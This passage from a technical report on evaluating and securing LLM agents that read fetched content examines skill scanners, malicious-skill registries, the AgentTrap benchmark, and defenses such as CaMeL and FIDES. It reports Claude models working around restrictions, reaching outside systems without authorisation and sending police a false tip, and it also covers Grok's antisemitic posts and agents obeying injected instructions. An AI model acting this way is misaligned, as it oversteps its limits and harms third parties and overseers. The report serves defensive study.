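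Other scanners rely more on where each value came from. *Scan Before You Install* (Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues, 2026) describes a scanner that labels anything from the network as less trusted by default. If a skill stores a web page's text in a variable and later runs that variable as a command, the scanner follows the label from one step to the next and reports the problem. When it cannot determine what a function does to the text, it keeps the label. This resembles the treatment of the unknown refund limit, because the scanner can establish, without reading the page, that the page's author could choose the command.

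Gandhi and colleagues ran this scanner on 1,587 skills from the 75 most-starred GitHub repositories that contain skills. It reported 59 problems, and three analysts from outside the research team confirmed 53. The confirmed problems came from 41 distinct weaknesses, 21 of which let injected content control the code or commands that a skill runs. The researchers found no malicious intent in any of the skills. One skill told the agent to treat an issue report's text as its specification and to work without pausing for approval.

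Following a value through a skill is harder when some of the steps are written in English. *From Instructions to Exploits* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to translate a skill's instructions into a small set of operations, such as reading a file or sending data. Its scanner joins these to the operations in the skill's scripts and applies fixed rules to the result. In one malicious skill for editing presentations, the instructions required the agent to run a backup script after each edit, and the script sent the file to an outside server. The instructions alone looked routine, and many legitimate scripts send data, but the combined path showed the user's file leaving the computer.

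The rules work only if the translation is correct. On 400 instruction steps from real skills, five language models translated between 92.5% and 94.5% correctly. Zhao and colleagues describe their set of operations as "not intended to be a complete semantic model of natural language". The scanner can therefore miss harmful behaviour even when the whole text is in the package.

Running a skill can provide evidence that its text does not. Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026), in *The Devil Wears Markdown*, combined static rules with a sandbox, an isolated environment in which an agent tried out each skill for up to five minutes. Language models then judged the evidence. They tested the system on 140 skills not used to develop it. Its F1 score was 0.70 with the skill's content alone, 0.85 with sandbox evidence, and 0.89 with static evidence as well.

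Using static evidence without the sandbox lowered the score to 0.50. In this setup, the system wrongly flagged only three of the 60 benign skills, down from 21, but missed 52 of the 80 malicious ones. The researchers ran each skill in the sandbox only once, so the results might differ on another run. They also tested Skill Scanner, an open-source tool from the networking company Cisco, on the same 140 skills.

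| Scanner | Harmful and harmless skills tested | Harmful skills flagged | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | 266 and 2,000 | 62% | 5% |
| Gandhi and colleagues | 3,877 and 1,643 | 95% | 7% |
| Zhao and colleagues, average over five models | 117 and 117 | 95% | 24% |
| Truong-Le and colleagues, with static and sandbox evidence | 80 and 60 | 85% | 8% |
| Cisco's Skill Scanner, default settings | 80 and 60 | 91% | 55% |

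Only the last two rows cover the same skills, so the table can't be used to rank all the scanners. Gandhi and colleagues also counted skills labelled "suspicious" as harmful. Turning on the optional language model in Cisco's scanner raised the number of harmless skills it flagged from 33 to 40 out of 60. The researchers used a small model, and a stronger one might do better.

### From flagged skills to confirmed ones

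Most skills in a public registry are harmless, so even a low rate of false alarms can produce more false alarms than real finds. Zhao and colleagues scanned 66,157 skills from the public registry ClawHub, and their scanner flagged 2,473. They ran the flagged skills, reviewed the evidence by hand, and confirmed 627 as malicious, or about a quarter, compared with about 80% in their balanced test. Two publishers produced 88% of the confirmed cases, so the count is weak evidence of how well the scanner finds an isolated attack.

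*Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) began with 98,380 skills from two other registries. The researchers used pattern rules and a language model to pick out 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake passwords and keys, and recorded its network traffic and file access for up to 60 seconds. In these runs, 762 candidates did something suspicious. Two researchers then compared each skill's behaviour with its description and confirmed 157 as malicious. One publisher accounted for more than half of the 157.

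Liu and colleagues call 157 a lower bound on the number of malicious skills. They reviewed 413 of the unconfirmed candidates and judged that 93.2% contained triggers that had not fired within the 60 seconds. If that rate held for all 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, there would be more than 3,800 dormant malicious skills. But they also say that most of the 605 skills that behaved suspiciously and failed the manual review were benign tools, which suggests that a larger share of the candidates is harmless than their sample found. The true number is probably higher than 157, but the study doesn't establish how much higher.

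### What scanners miss in fetched content

A scanner can often detect that a skill fetches something, but not what the skill will receive. Gandhi and colleagues state that their scanner does not recover code "fetched from the network". Analysts who audited 52 skills by hand found nine problems, eight of which the scanner had also reported. The scanner missed the ninth, in which the program that manages skills fetched content from a registry during installation, and this content became standing instructions for the agent in later sessions.

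Zhao and colleagues write that their scanner "may not fully capture runtime-resolved resources". For example, it can recognise a well-known location for passwords, but may miss a password file whose location the program works out only while running.

Downloading and running outside code was the most common attack technique that Liu and colleagues found, accounting for 159 of the 632 malicious features they labelled. Chen and colleagues' scanner flagged only eight of 29 samples of remote-script attacks, the closest they came to testing content that changes after a scan. In a remote-script attack, the package may contain little more than one command and a web address, so a scanner has few signs to detect.

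Legitimate software often uses the same kind of command. The system of Truong-Le and colleagues wrongly flagged one harmless skill, a research tool whose setup instructions downloaded and ran the vendor's installation script. Reviewers cannot tell from the command alone whether it is dangerous, because that depends on what the server sends. They could not tell from the sandbox either, because the researchers had told the agent not to "run unknown remote code", so it was supposed to record such commands and skip them. If the agent had run the script, the result would have covered only the version on the server that day.

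Gandhi and colleagues deal with this case by considering who owns the source. When their scanner checks a possible problem, it exempts code from the official distribution channel of the tool that the skill names. This probably removes many false alarms, but it means trusting the owner, since the scanner has still not examined the code.

The Next Web's *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* reports that in June 2026 a security firm's test skill received clean verdicts although it linked to a page outside the scan, and that the firm later changed the page. A reviewer should therefore treat a clean verdict as covering only the package, and add every outside address to the inventory even if the scanner flags nothing.

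Other skills on the same computer can also supply content that a scanner has not examined. When Gandhi and colleagues analysed their 1,587 skills together, they found two pairs of skills that an attacker could exploit only by combining the skills in the pair. In one pair, the first skill retrieves text from an agent's past sessions and the second posts messages to Slack, a workplace chat service. The scanner had reported no problem in either skill on its own. The researchers placed hostile instructions in a web page that the agent had supposedly fetched in an earlier session. One agent followed them in two of 12 runs, and another in seven of 12.

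## Evaluating a model that will read documents and tool outputs not yet written

Static analysis has to assume that a language model might do anything its tools allow. A reviewer has to run the model to find out what it tends to do. But the reviewer can only run it on existing documents and tool replies or ones made up for the test, and the model will read others after release.

For each test of the refund assistant, the tester chooses a customer's message, some help pages, a reply from the order-lookup tool and a refund limit, then checks which refund the assistant issues, if any.

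What the results mean depends on how the tester chooses the test cases. If the tester picks 300 past requests at random from the shop's records, with the pages and order records that went with them, the share of failures estimates how often the assistant would fail on such requests. If the tester instead writes 300 awkward cases by hand, the assistant will probably fail more often and the developers will learn more. But nobody knows how common those cases are among real customers, so the failure rate doesn't predict how often the assistant would fail on a normal day.

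### Frozen, live and simulated content

A tester creates a frozen environment by saving the help pages and tool replies and giving the assistant the saved versions. Developers can then change the prompt, repeat the tests, and attribute any difference in the results to the new prompt or to the model's randomness.

A saved copy of the help site is out of date as soon as someone edits the site. Tools are harder to copy than pages because their replies depend on the query. If the assistant looks up an order that the tester didn't save, the copy contains no reply. If the assistant issues a refund and looks up the same order again, the saved record still shows no refund. A test for double refunds therefore needs a small working imitation of the order database.

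OpenAI uses a stored copy on a much larger scale. Kitson (2026), in *OpenAI disables live Internet access during training of advanced AI models*, reports that the company's most advanced models now work with a stored version of the web during training. OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes offline environments for evaluation as well. The company's reason was security. Kitson adds that some of its monitoring and testing still needs outside connections.

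In a live test, the assistant reads the real help site and queries the real order-lookup server. This exposes it to things a tester might not think to copy, such as slow replies, error pages and a comment a customer posted that morning. But if the assistant fails, the page may have changed before anyone can repeat the run. The tester should save everything the assistant reads, so that they can replay a failed run as a frozen test.

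Live tests can also have real consequences. For the refund assistant, the tester can replace the refund function with one that only records the request. This is harder for an agent that browses the open web, because it reads pages and submits forms over the same connection.

Simulated content, which testers write or generate, lets them try conditions that have not occurred yet, such as an empty reply from the tool or a help page that contradicts the refund limit. Hostile content is simulated content that testers write to make the model misbehave.

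| Set-up | Repeatable | Can affect outsiders | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen copy | Yes, apart from the model's randomness | No, if the copy is really offline | Goes stale, and has no reply to unexpected queries |
| Live access | No | Yes | Covers only what the sites and tools return that day |
| Simulated ordinary content | Yes, apart from the model's randomness | No, if the environment is isolated | May not resemble real content |
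| Simulated hostile content | Yes, apart from the model's randomness | No, if the environment is isolated | Covers only attacks that the testers thought of |

### Live tests on real websites

In October 2026, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* described four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own page-fetching tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

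Anthropic had asked its model Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. On July 18, the model reached a page about an unsolved murder and sent in a tip through a Philadelphia police form. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site contained no description of the killer. Its instructions told it never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not rule out submitting forms.

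Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police learned of the tip only when Anthropic contacted them in October, nearly 12 weeks later. They found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached an investigator.

The test did find a fault. Whoever wrote the list of forbidden actions had probably not imagined a police tip form, and the randomly chosen pages included one. A frozen copy that included this page would have revealed the same fault without sending the police anything.

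Anthropic classed most of the behaviours as "persistence", meaning that when Claude cannot complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. A frozen copy with missing pages is a kind of restriction, so a tester choosing a set-up should not rely on the model to stay inside it.

After these findings, Anthropic cut live web access for its internal evaluations, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Bot Mutiny quotes the company as saying access will stay off until it confirms that its monitoring measures "reliably catch behaviors like these".

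The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, has also changed its practice and no longer leaves internet access on as standard in its cyber tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network and deliberately left internet access on, as was then standard. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise in ways that affected real people and organisations. The rate is weak evidence about agents doing ordinary work, because the task was to break into something and Anthropic's usual cyber safeguards were off.

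Testers can also run a test on live systems without knowing it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to outside systems. An evaluation partner had built the tests. Claude's instructions said it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the simulation to the open internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in an initial search of about 141,000 transcripts. That search missed a set of transcripts containing the fourth, and Anthropic later widened it to about 481 million transcripts.

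A tester can guard against this by trying to reach an outside address from within the environment before the first run and checking the network logs afterwards.

### What 300 clean runs establish

Suppose the reviewer draws 300 requests at random from the shop's recent records, runs them on a frozen copy, and finds no wrong refunds. If the assistant's true failure rate is p, the probability of 300 clean runs in a row is (1 − p)^300. The reviewer looks for the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

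```
(1 − p)^300 = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099
```

If the true rate were above about 1%, fewer than one in 20 such test series would come out clean. Statisticians therefore call 1% a 95% upper bound. A common shortcut, the rule of three, estimates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of clean runs.

At 10,000 requests a day, a rate of 1% means about 100 wrong refunds a day. The true number may be far lower, or zero, but the reviewer cannot tell from these tests. The reviewer needs about 3,000 clean runs to bring the bound down to one in 1,000, and about 30,000, or three days of the shop's traffic, to bring it down to one wrong refund a day. A single failure in 300 runs would raise the bound from 1% to about 1.6%.

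The calculation assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose the reviewer had instead used 30 different help pages and run ten requests on each. If the wording of the page entirely determines whether the assistant fails, all ten requests on a page have the same result. The reviewer then has 30 independent observations rather than 300, and the bound is 9.5%.

The bound is also weaker for any part of the system that the tests rarely reached. If the assistant opened a help page in only 100 of the 300 runs, the bound for requests that involve a help page is about 3%. Scoring mistakes have a similar effect. If an automated grader overlooks half of all wrong refunds, the bound for the 300 runs doubles to about 2%.

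### When the content drifts

All of these figures apply to content like that in the tests. Let q be the share of future requests for which the fetched content lies outside the tested distribution. For the remaining share, 1 − q, the assistant fails at a rate of at most p. For the share q, the tests provide no information, so the bound has to allow for failure every time:

```
failure rate ≤ (1 − q)p + q
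```

With p = 1% and q = 2%, this gives 0.98 × 0.01 + 0.02 = 0.0298, or about 3%. The 2% of requests with unfamiliar content triple the bound, to about 300 wrong refunds a day.

More testing on the old content helps only a little. With 3,000 clean runs instead of 300, p falls to 0.1%, but the overall bound falls only to 2.1% and can never fall below q.

A small edit can make q large because q is a share of requests, not pages. If the shop rewrites its returns policy and half of all requests lead the assistant to read that page, q could be 50% even though staff changed one page out of hundreds. The assistant will probably handle most of those requests correctly, but the old tests don't establish that.

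Nobody can measure q on the day of review, since it depends on later edits, but the shop can estimate it from its history. If 2% of requests in a typical week involve a page that staff edited during that week, then 2% is a reasonable estimate for the first week after the review. A longer period needs a higher estimate. This method is cautious because it counts every edited page as unfamiliar, although many edits only correct a spelling.

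The reviewer can also widen the tested distribution by using versions of the help pages from different months over the past two years, as well as today's. A new page that resembles some of those versions then lies within the distribution, and q is smaller.

### When somebody chooses the content

The bound fails completely if an adversary chooses the content, because the 1% is an average over ordinary pages. Suppose one comment in a million would make the assistant refund an order that nobody returned. A random sample of 300 will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker can search for it and use it every time. q is then 100% for the attacker's requests, and so is the bound.

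Repetition also favours the attacker. Even if an attack works only 1% of the time, someone who tries it 300 times has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, as long as the attempts are independent.

Tests with hostile content are still worth running. One successful attack proves that the failure is possible and gives the developers an example to work on. But if no attack succeeds, the reviewer can make a statistical claim only about attacks like those in the tests. Attacks that testers adapt to the system provide better evidence than attacks from a standard list, though they still leave out whatever the testers did not think of.

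A reviewer making a claim about hostile content in general has to rely on a safeguard that holds whatever the model does, such as the $200 cap in ordinary code or a design that keeps retrieved text from steering actions.

### Safety with and without retrieval

Harmless documents can also change a model's behaviour. Several studies have tested this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where a program looks up documents and adds them to the model's input, as the refund assistant does with help pages.

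*RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) compared models with and without documents retrieved from Wikipedia. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe responses 0.3% of the time without retrieval and 7.9% of the time when given safe documents. In the retrieval setting, 81.8% of the unsafe responses came after safe documents, so unsafe documents cannot explain most of the problem.

A reviewer who tested only the bare model could easily have missed this. In 300 runs, a reviewer has about a 41% chance of seeing no failures if the failure rate is 0.3%, but should expect about 24 failures if it is 7.9%.

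*Safety Degradation in AI Agents* (2025) reached a similar conclusion after testing several models on how often they refused harmful requests, how biased their answers were, and how harmful their answers were. All three measures got worse once the researchers added retrieval, even in models with strong safety training and safety prompts. The mere presence of retrieved text appeared to shift the models' behaviour, and neither the number of documents nor the accuracy of retrieval seemed to be the main cause. The experiments covered only short interactions in English, and the paper lists changing web environments as future work.

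Input length may be part of the explanation. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) cites earlier findings that when inputs are long, models are worse at recognising harmful content and more likely to answer harmful questions. To separate the possible causes, the researchers tested models with no retrieval, with random documents, with documents on the topic of the question, and with documents that contained the exact answer.

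Comparing a model's results with no documents to its results with random ones isolates the effect of extra text. Comparing random documents with relevant ones isolates the effect of being on topic, and using documents that contain the answer adds the effect of having it available.

The refund assistant's reviewer could copy this design. If the assistant makes more wrong refunds with random help pages than with none, better pages won't solve the problem, and the developers should look at how much text they pass to the model. If errors appear only with pages about returns, the wording of those pages is a more likely cause.

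The effect may not be the same size in the much larger models that companies now use as it is in Llama-3-8B. But the studies give a reviewer good reason not to accept a supplier's safety results for a model without retrieval as evidence about the same model with retrieval.

### AgentTrap

Two benchmarks from 2024, AgentDojo and InjecAgent, placed an attacker's instructions in outside content or tool replies and measured whether agents followed them. *AgentTrap* (Zhuang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) instead put the attack in the skills an agent installs, where the hostile step can look like a normal part of the task.

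AgentTrap has 141 tasks, 91 with a malicious skill and 50 with a harmless one. In each, the user makes an ordinary request, such as editing a slide deck or summarising a document. Ten of the malicious tasks use real skills from the ClawHub registry. For the other 81, the researchers inserted attacks into popular harmless skills. An attack might appear in the skill's instructions, in a script, or in text that a script prints while the agent is working.

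The agent runs in a sandbox with fake passwords and network destinations, so the attacks cannot hurt anyone. For each task, the researchers defined in advance the evidence of a successful attack, such as a file arriving at a forbidden destination. Automatic checks look for this evidence where possible, and a language model judges the remaining cases from the record of the run.

Zhuang and colleagues ran the tasks both with the model using only a minimal set of tools and with it inside a coding agent (OpenAI's Codex CLI or Anthropic's Claude Code) that adds its own prompts and rules. The table shows how many of the 91 attacks succeeded and how many the agent explicitly blocked or refused.

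| Model | Minimal tools: succeeded | Minimal tools: blocked | Coding agent: succeeded | Coding agent: blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 43 | 0 | 64 | 2 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 55 | 0 | 54 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku | 27 | 1 | 72 | 3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 17 | 30 | 33 | 56 |
| GLM 5.1 | 73 | 10 | – | – |
| Kimi K2.6 | 75 | 5 | – | – |

The researchers also ran GLM 5.1 and another model inside a third agent, OpenClaw, but that combination was unstable, and they do not treat the results as reliable. All these models now have successors, which may do better.

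Most of the remaining runs counted as neither a success nor a defence. GPT-5.4-mini with minimal tools blocked no attacks, and 48 of its 91 runs ended without the attack taking place. In ten of these, the attack did not trigger, and in the other 38 there was no evidence of it. Zhuang and colleagues do not credit the model for avoiding attacks by luck. When the same model ran inside Codex CLI, it reached more of the hostile material, and 21 more attacks succeeded.

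A reviewer who counted only failures would therefore have rated the first set-up as safer. Before recording a pass for the refund assistant, a reviewer needs to check that the model read the hostile help page.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the numbers of blocked and successful attacks were both almost twice as high inside Claude Code as with minimal tools, because nearly every run in Claude Code reached the attack. The change for Claude Haiku is harder to interpret, since 56 of its 91 runs with minimal tools were inconclusive.

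The researchers also gave Claude Sonnet the standing instructions and memory file of an imaginary solo developer. With these files, it blocked 52 attacks instead of 56, and 31 succeeded instead of 33. Zhuang and colleagues call this direct evidence that a user's own files can change an agent's security. But with only one recorded outcome per task, a difference of four tasks could be chance, and the researchers also judged these runs from a fuller record. The effect is plausible, but this experiment only weakly supports it.

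Agents did comparatively well against prompt injections and hidden text, which several recognised as suspicious. They did worst when the attack resembled routine set-up work, such as changing a configuration file or connecting an MCP server. A good score on a prompt-injection benchmark may therefore be weak evidence of how an agent will handle a help page that contains no obvious command but describes a harmful step as shop policy.

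A model that refused everything would also prevent attacks, so the benchmark includes 50 harmless tasks. Claude Sonnet was too defensive on five of them with minimal tools and on none inside Claude Code. No other model in the table was too defensive on any.

Scanning the skill files in advance worked better than most of the agents' own defences. The best existing scanner flagged 50 of the 91 malicious skills. A scanner that the researchers built from GPT-5.4-mini and their own prompt flagged 80, along with two of the 50 harmless ones. The same team designed the attacks and the prompt, so the scanner may do less well on other people's attacks. GPT-5.4-mini stopped almost none of these attacks when it was the agent, so a model that recognises a harmful skill when asked may not do so while working.

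AgentTrap spreads its attacks across 16 kinds of harm instead of matching how often each occurs in real registries, so a reviewer cannot use its success rates to estimate how likely a given installation is to go wrong.

### Grok, July 2025

In July 2025, a change outside the model altered the behaviour of Grok, xAI's chatbot, which replies to users' posts on the social network X. On July 8, it praised Adolf Hitler, posted antisemitic remarks and called itself "MechaHitler".

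xAI traced this to an update at about 11 pm Pacific time on July 7, according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*. The update changed code upstream of the chatbot, meaning code that runs before the model does. KOST 103.5's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025) quotes the company's statement that the update was active for 16 hours and was independent of the underlying language model.

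According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, an outdated instruction had slipped into Grok's system prompt, the standing text a developer places before each conversation. It led Grok to mirror the tone and context of posts on X. xAI said the update made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, as quoted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *xAI apologizes for Grok's extremist antisemitic posts*. The failure thus required both an instruction and fetched content. xAI removed the old code, restructured the system and published the new prompt.

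This is xAI's own account, and the company had an interest in clearing its model. Even if every detail is right, the model contributed, because it could have refused to write such posts under any instruction. Musk said at the time that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts".

Suppose an evaluator had tested only Grok's weights, the numbers a model learns in training. By xAI's account, the update did not change the weights, so the evaluator would have got the same results on July 6 and July 8. (Weights can also change, when a provider replaces the model behind an unchanged name.) The evaluator could have instructed the model to match the tone of a thread, added some extremist posts, and recorded what it wrote. That might have supported a useful conditional claim, such as "this model writes extremist replies when instructed to mirror extremist posts", but no test of the weights could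 have shown that xAI would add such an instruction on July 7.

Testing the whole system just before the update would also have missed the problem, but testing it just afterwards, with the new prompt and a sample of current posts, would have had a good chance of finding it, since users saw the results within a day.

A few days later, a related fault appeared in Grok 4, a newer version. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that Grok 4 had no surname, so when users asked for one, it searched the web and found a viral meme in which Grok called itself "MechaHitler". When users asked what it thought about a subject, it sometimes searched for what xAI or Musk had said, to align itself with the company. xAI changed the prompt again, this time telling the model to base its responses on independent analysis.

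The first failure created the content that caused the second. A frozen copy of the web from before July 8 could not have contained the meme, and a simulation would have contained it only if somebody had happened to invent it. But a tester who asked Grok 4 for its surname in either environment could have noticed that it searched the web for the answer. The tester would then have known that anyone who published a popular page about Grok could influence what it said about itself.

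## Limiting what fetched content can make the system do

Developers can design a system so that future changes to a help page it fetches matter less. A reviewer can then determine from the code what any page could cause the system to do, without having to predict what the page will contain.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes that once an agent has read untrusted input, it must be impossible for that input to trigger an action with harmful side effects. The refund assistant can't follow this rule completely because it has to read the returns policy before it decides on a refund, but its developers can still limit the harm from a bad decision.

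### Limits and permissions in ordinary code

The simplest protection is a limit that the model cannot change, such as the $200 cap on each refund.

Code can also limit which values the model can pass to a function. If a refund function accepts a card number, a hostile page can supply one. The function can instead accept only an order and an amount, and send the money back to the payment method in the shop's own records, so that the model cannot specify another destination. The reviewer should check where those records come from. If the code took the card details from the outside firm's order-lookup tool, that firm could redirect every refund.

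Developers should also give an agent only the access its task requires. For a customer service chatbot, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest blocking access to other customers' data during a session, since a customer might otherwise persuade the model to return somebody else's order. Even an agent with few tools can be unsafe. In another of their examples, an assistant has only two commands, one to find files and one to move them, but injected text could still make it find sensitive files and move them to a public drive.

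Permissions can also change during a run. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and permissions but never obeys untrusted text. The real agent counts as secure if it reveals nothing to an attacker that the imaginary one would not. The paper gives a computer-checked proof that an agent meets this standard if, at the first untrusted read, the program permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call. The proof assumes that each injection causes a single tool call and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. If the program withdraws the tools even slightly later, the model can call them first.

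This protection makes an agent less useful. An agent that has lost its email tool can't reply to the email it has just read, and the refund assistant could no longer pay refunds. The theorem also covers only data leaks, so it doesn't rule out wrong refunds.

Requiring human approval lets an agent keep a tool, but the protection depends on exactly what the person approves. In one of Dongol's examples, a user approves a reply, and the program then allows the next message whatever it contains. An injected instruction uses that approval to send private data instead. The shop's staff should therefore approve "$80 on order 4417", and the code should reject any other amount or order.

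### Isolation and typed values

Isolation limits the damage when a tool or script misbehaves. *SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) describes an agent that can run each tool in a temporary container with no network access, a read-only file system, an unprivileged user account and a time limit. But a container doesn't prevent misuse of the connections it permits. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that if a sandbox allows email, an injected prompt can still make the system send sensitive data in a plausible message.

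A schema gives more protection if it avoids free-text fields where possible. Suppose a separate model with no tools reads the help page and must answer "returnable", "not returnable" or "unclear", and the code rejects anything else. The page's author can influence the answer but can't get a sentence through to the model that chooses actions. An answer with N possible values carries at most log₂ N bits, or about 1.6 bits for three values, while a 500-character paragraph at eight bits per character can carry up to 4,000 bits.

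A schema that limits the answer to one bit reduces the kinds of harm a page can do, but does not make the answer correct. An attacker who gets the system to answer "returnable" can still get an undeserved refund.

### Labelling data by its source

Some tasks have to pass free text along, for example to summarise a page and email the summary. Information-flow control allows this by attaching labels to each value that record whether its source is trusted and who may read it. When the program combines two values, the result gets the stricter label:

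```
trusted + untrusted              →  untrusted
readers {A, B, C} + {B, C, D}    →  readers {B, C}
```

A model's summary of an untrusted page is also untrusted. Before each sensitive tool call, ordinary code checks the text's source labels against a policy, such as "the recipient's address must come from a trusted source". The code doesn't have to recognise an attack, because it checks only where the text came from.

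Labels work badly in an ordinary agent, where everything goes into one conversation. Once the agent reads a single web page, the whole conversation is untrusted and the policy blocks every sensitive action. Newer designs avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that chooses the actions.

### How CaMeL works

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, a program that carries out a plan step by step. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how the parts fit together. A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a plan in a restricted form of Python before it has seen any untrusted content. The interpreter runs the plan and calls the tools. When a step requires understanding a text, the interpreter hands the text to a quarantined model. The quarantined model has no tools and can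 only return a value, which the privileged model never sees.

Suppose a user wants to tell Bob about a meeting, and Bob's address is somewhere in a chat channel. Slightly simplified from an example by Nikolaou and colleagues, the plan is:

```
messages = read_channel_messages("general")
email = quarantined_model("Extract Bob's email", messages)
send_direct_message(email, "Meeting at 3pm")
```

An attacker might post an instruction in the channel to forward all messages to an outside address. The quarantined model may try to follow the instruction, but it has no tools, and the plan contains no forwarding step.

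The attacker could instead post a false address for Bob. The plan would then run as written and send the message to the attacker. To prevent this, the interpreter records the source and permitted readers of every value, including that the variable `email` came from the channel. Before each tool call, it runs a policy, a short function that allows or denies the call. A policy could refuse any recipient whose address came from an untrusted source, but it would also refuse Bob's real address if that came from the same channel.

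CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, which suits a personal assistant. The refund assistant's users are customers, some of whom may want money they aren't owed. If a model wrote the plan from a customer's message, the customer could ask for one that skips the check for a returned parcel. The shop's developers should therefore write the plans themselves, such as one for refunds, one for order queries and one for policy questions, and let the model choose only which plan fits the message.

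### What the protection costs

CaMeL blocks nearly all attacks in tests, but agents complete fewer tasks with it. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded in an adapted run of CaMeL on the AgentDojo benchmark. CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 harmless tasks, while SecureClaw, a competing defence, completed 59. SecureClaw's developers ran this test, and their adaptation may have put CaMeL at a disadvantage.

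*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL with newer models in systems where one agent delegates work to others. The tests set no policies, so the results mainly reflect the effect of fixing the plan. On a benchmark of industrial maintenance tasks, CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Stronger models seem to be better at planning for things they can't see yet, so the reduction may continue to shrink as models improve.

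On a second benchmark, the average attack success rate fell from 12.9% to 0.2%. Most of the drop came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks even without CaMeL, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that stronger attacks might succeed. For such a model, CaMeL's main benefit is that the reviewer can explain why an injected instruction cannot add a step, which they couldn't do from a clean test result alone.

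Policies reduce usefulness further. Garby, Gordon and Sands (2026) report in *The LLMbda Calculus* that turning them on halves CaMeL's usefulness on AgentDojo's banking tasks.

### FIDES and later designs

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents Microsoft's FIDES, in which the planning model works one step at a time, as in an ordinary agent. When a tool returns untrusted text, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. Trusted parts of the reply stay visible. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about its contents. If the planner opens the variable, the conversation becomes untrusted, and the policy may block later actions.

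The table shows the percentage of harmless AgentDojo tasks that agents completed using GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

| Type of task | Ordinary agent, no policy checks | Ordinary agent, policy checks | FIDES, policy checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Email, calendar and files | 75.0 | 37.0 | 59.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 | 41.0 |
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 | 52.5 |
| Slack | 93.3 | 20.0 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, no attack achieved its goal in a way that broke the policies. Without them, 21 attacks succeeded against FIDES because the planner could open a variable and continue unchecked. FIDES did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks. The policy for those tasks allowed many tools even after the agent had read untrusted text, and GPT-4o often handled the variables badly. With o1, a stronger model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

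Girrens and Wang's system, SPA, fixes the whole plan and checks the labels throughout it before any tool runs. In tests with GPT-5.4-nano, adding the label checks reduced attack success from 0.4% to 0.0% and task completion from 53.0% to 29.0%. The security gain was small because the attacks relied mainly on injected instructions, which a fixed plan already stops. Label checks matter more when an attacker swaps a value, such as the account number on an invoice.

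How much usefulness an agent loses depends largely on the policy being enforced. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026) tested two policies on AgentDojo, using the same enforcement software and a filter on the available tools for both. The agent completed 33.2% of harmless tasks under FIDES's policy and 62.5% under a different policy based on where data came from.

A system can also ask a person to approve a blocked action instead of abandoning it. In *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), agents that asked only when a call failed the label check needed 1.5 to 2.6 times fewer approvals than an agent without labels, and completed as many tasks. A planner that considered the policy in advance needed even fewer. Reducing approval requests matters for safety as well as convenience, since Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired or overloaded people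 approve unsafe actions.

### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

Sometimes an agent can't know its next step until it has read something. Many of the banking tasks that FIDES failed involved reading a file and following its instructions, which the policy is meant to prevent. Costa and colleagues classed about 44% of the banking tasks as dependent on data in this way, but only 5% of the email, calendar and file tasks.

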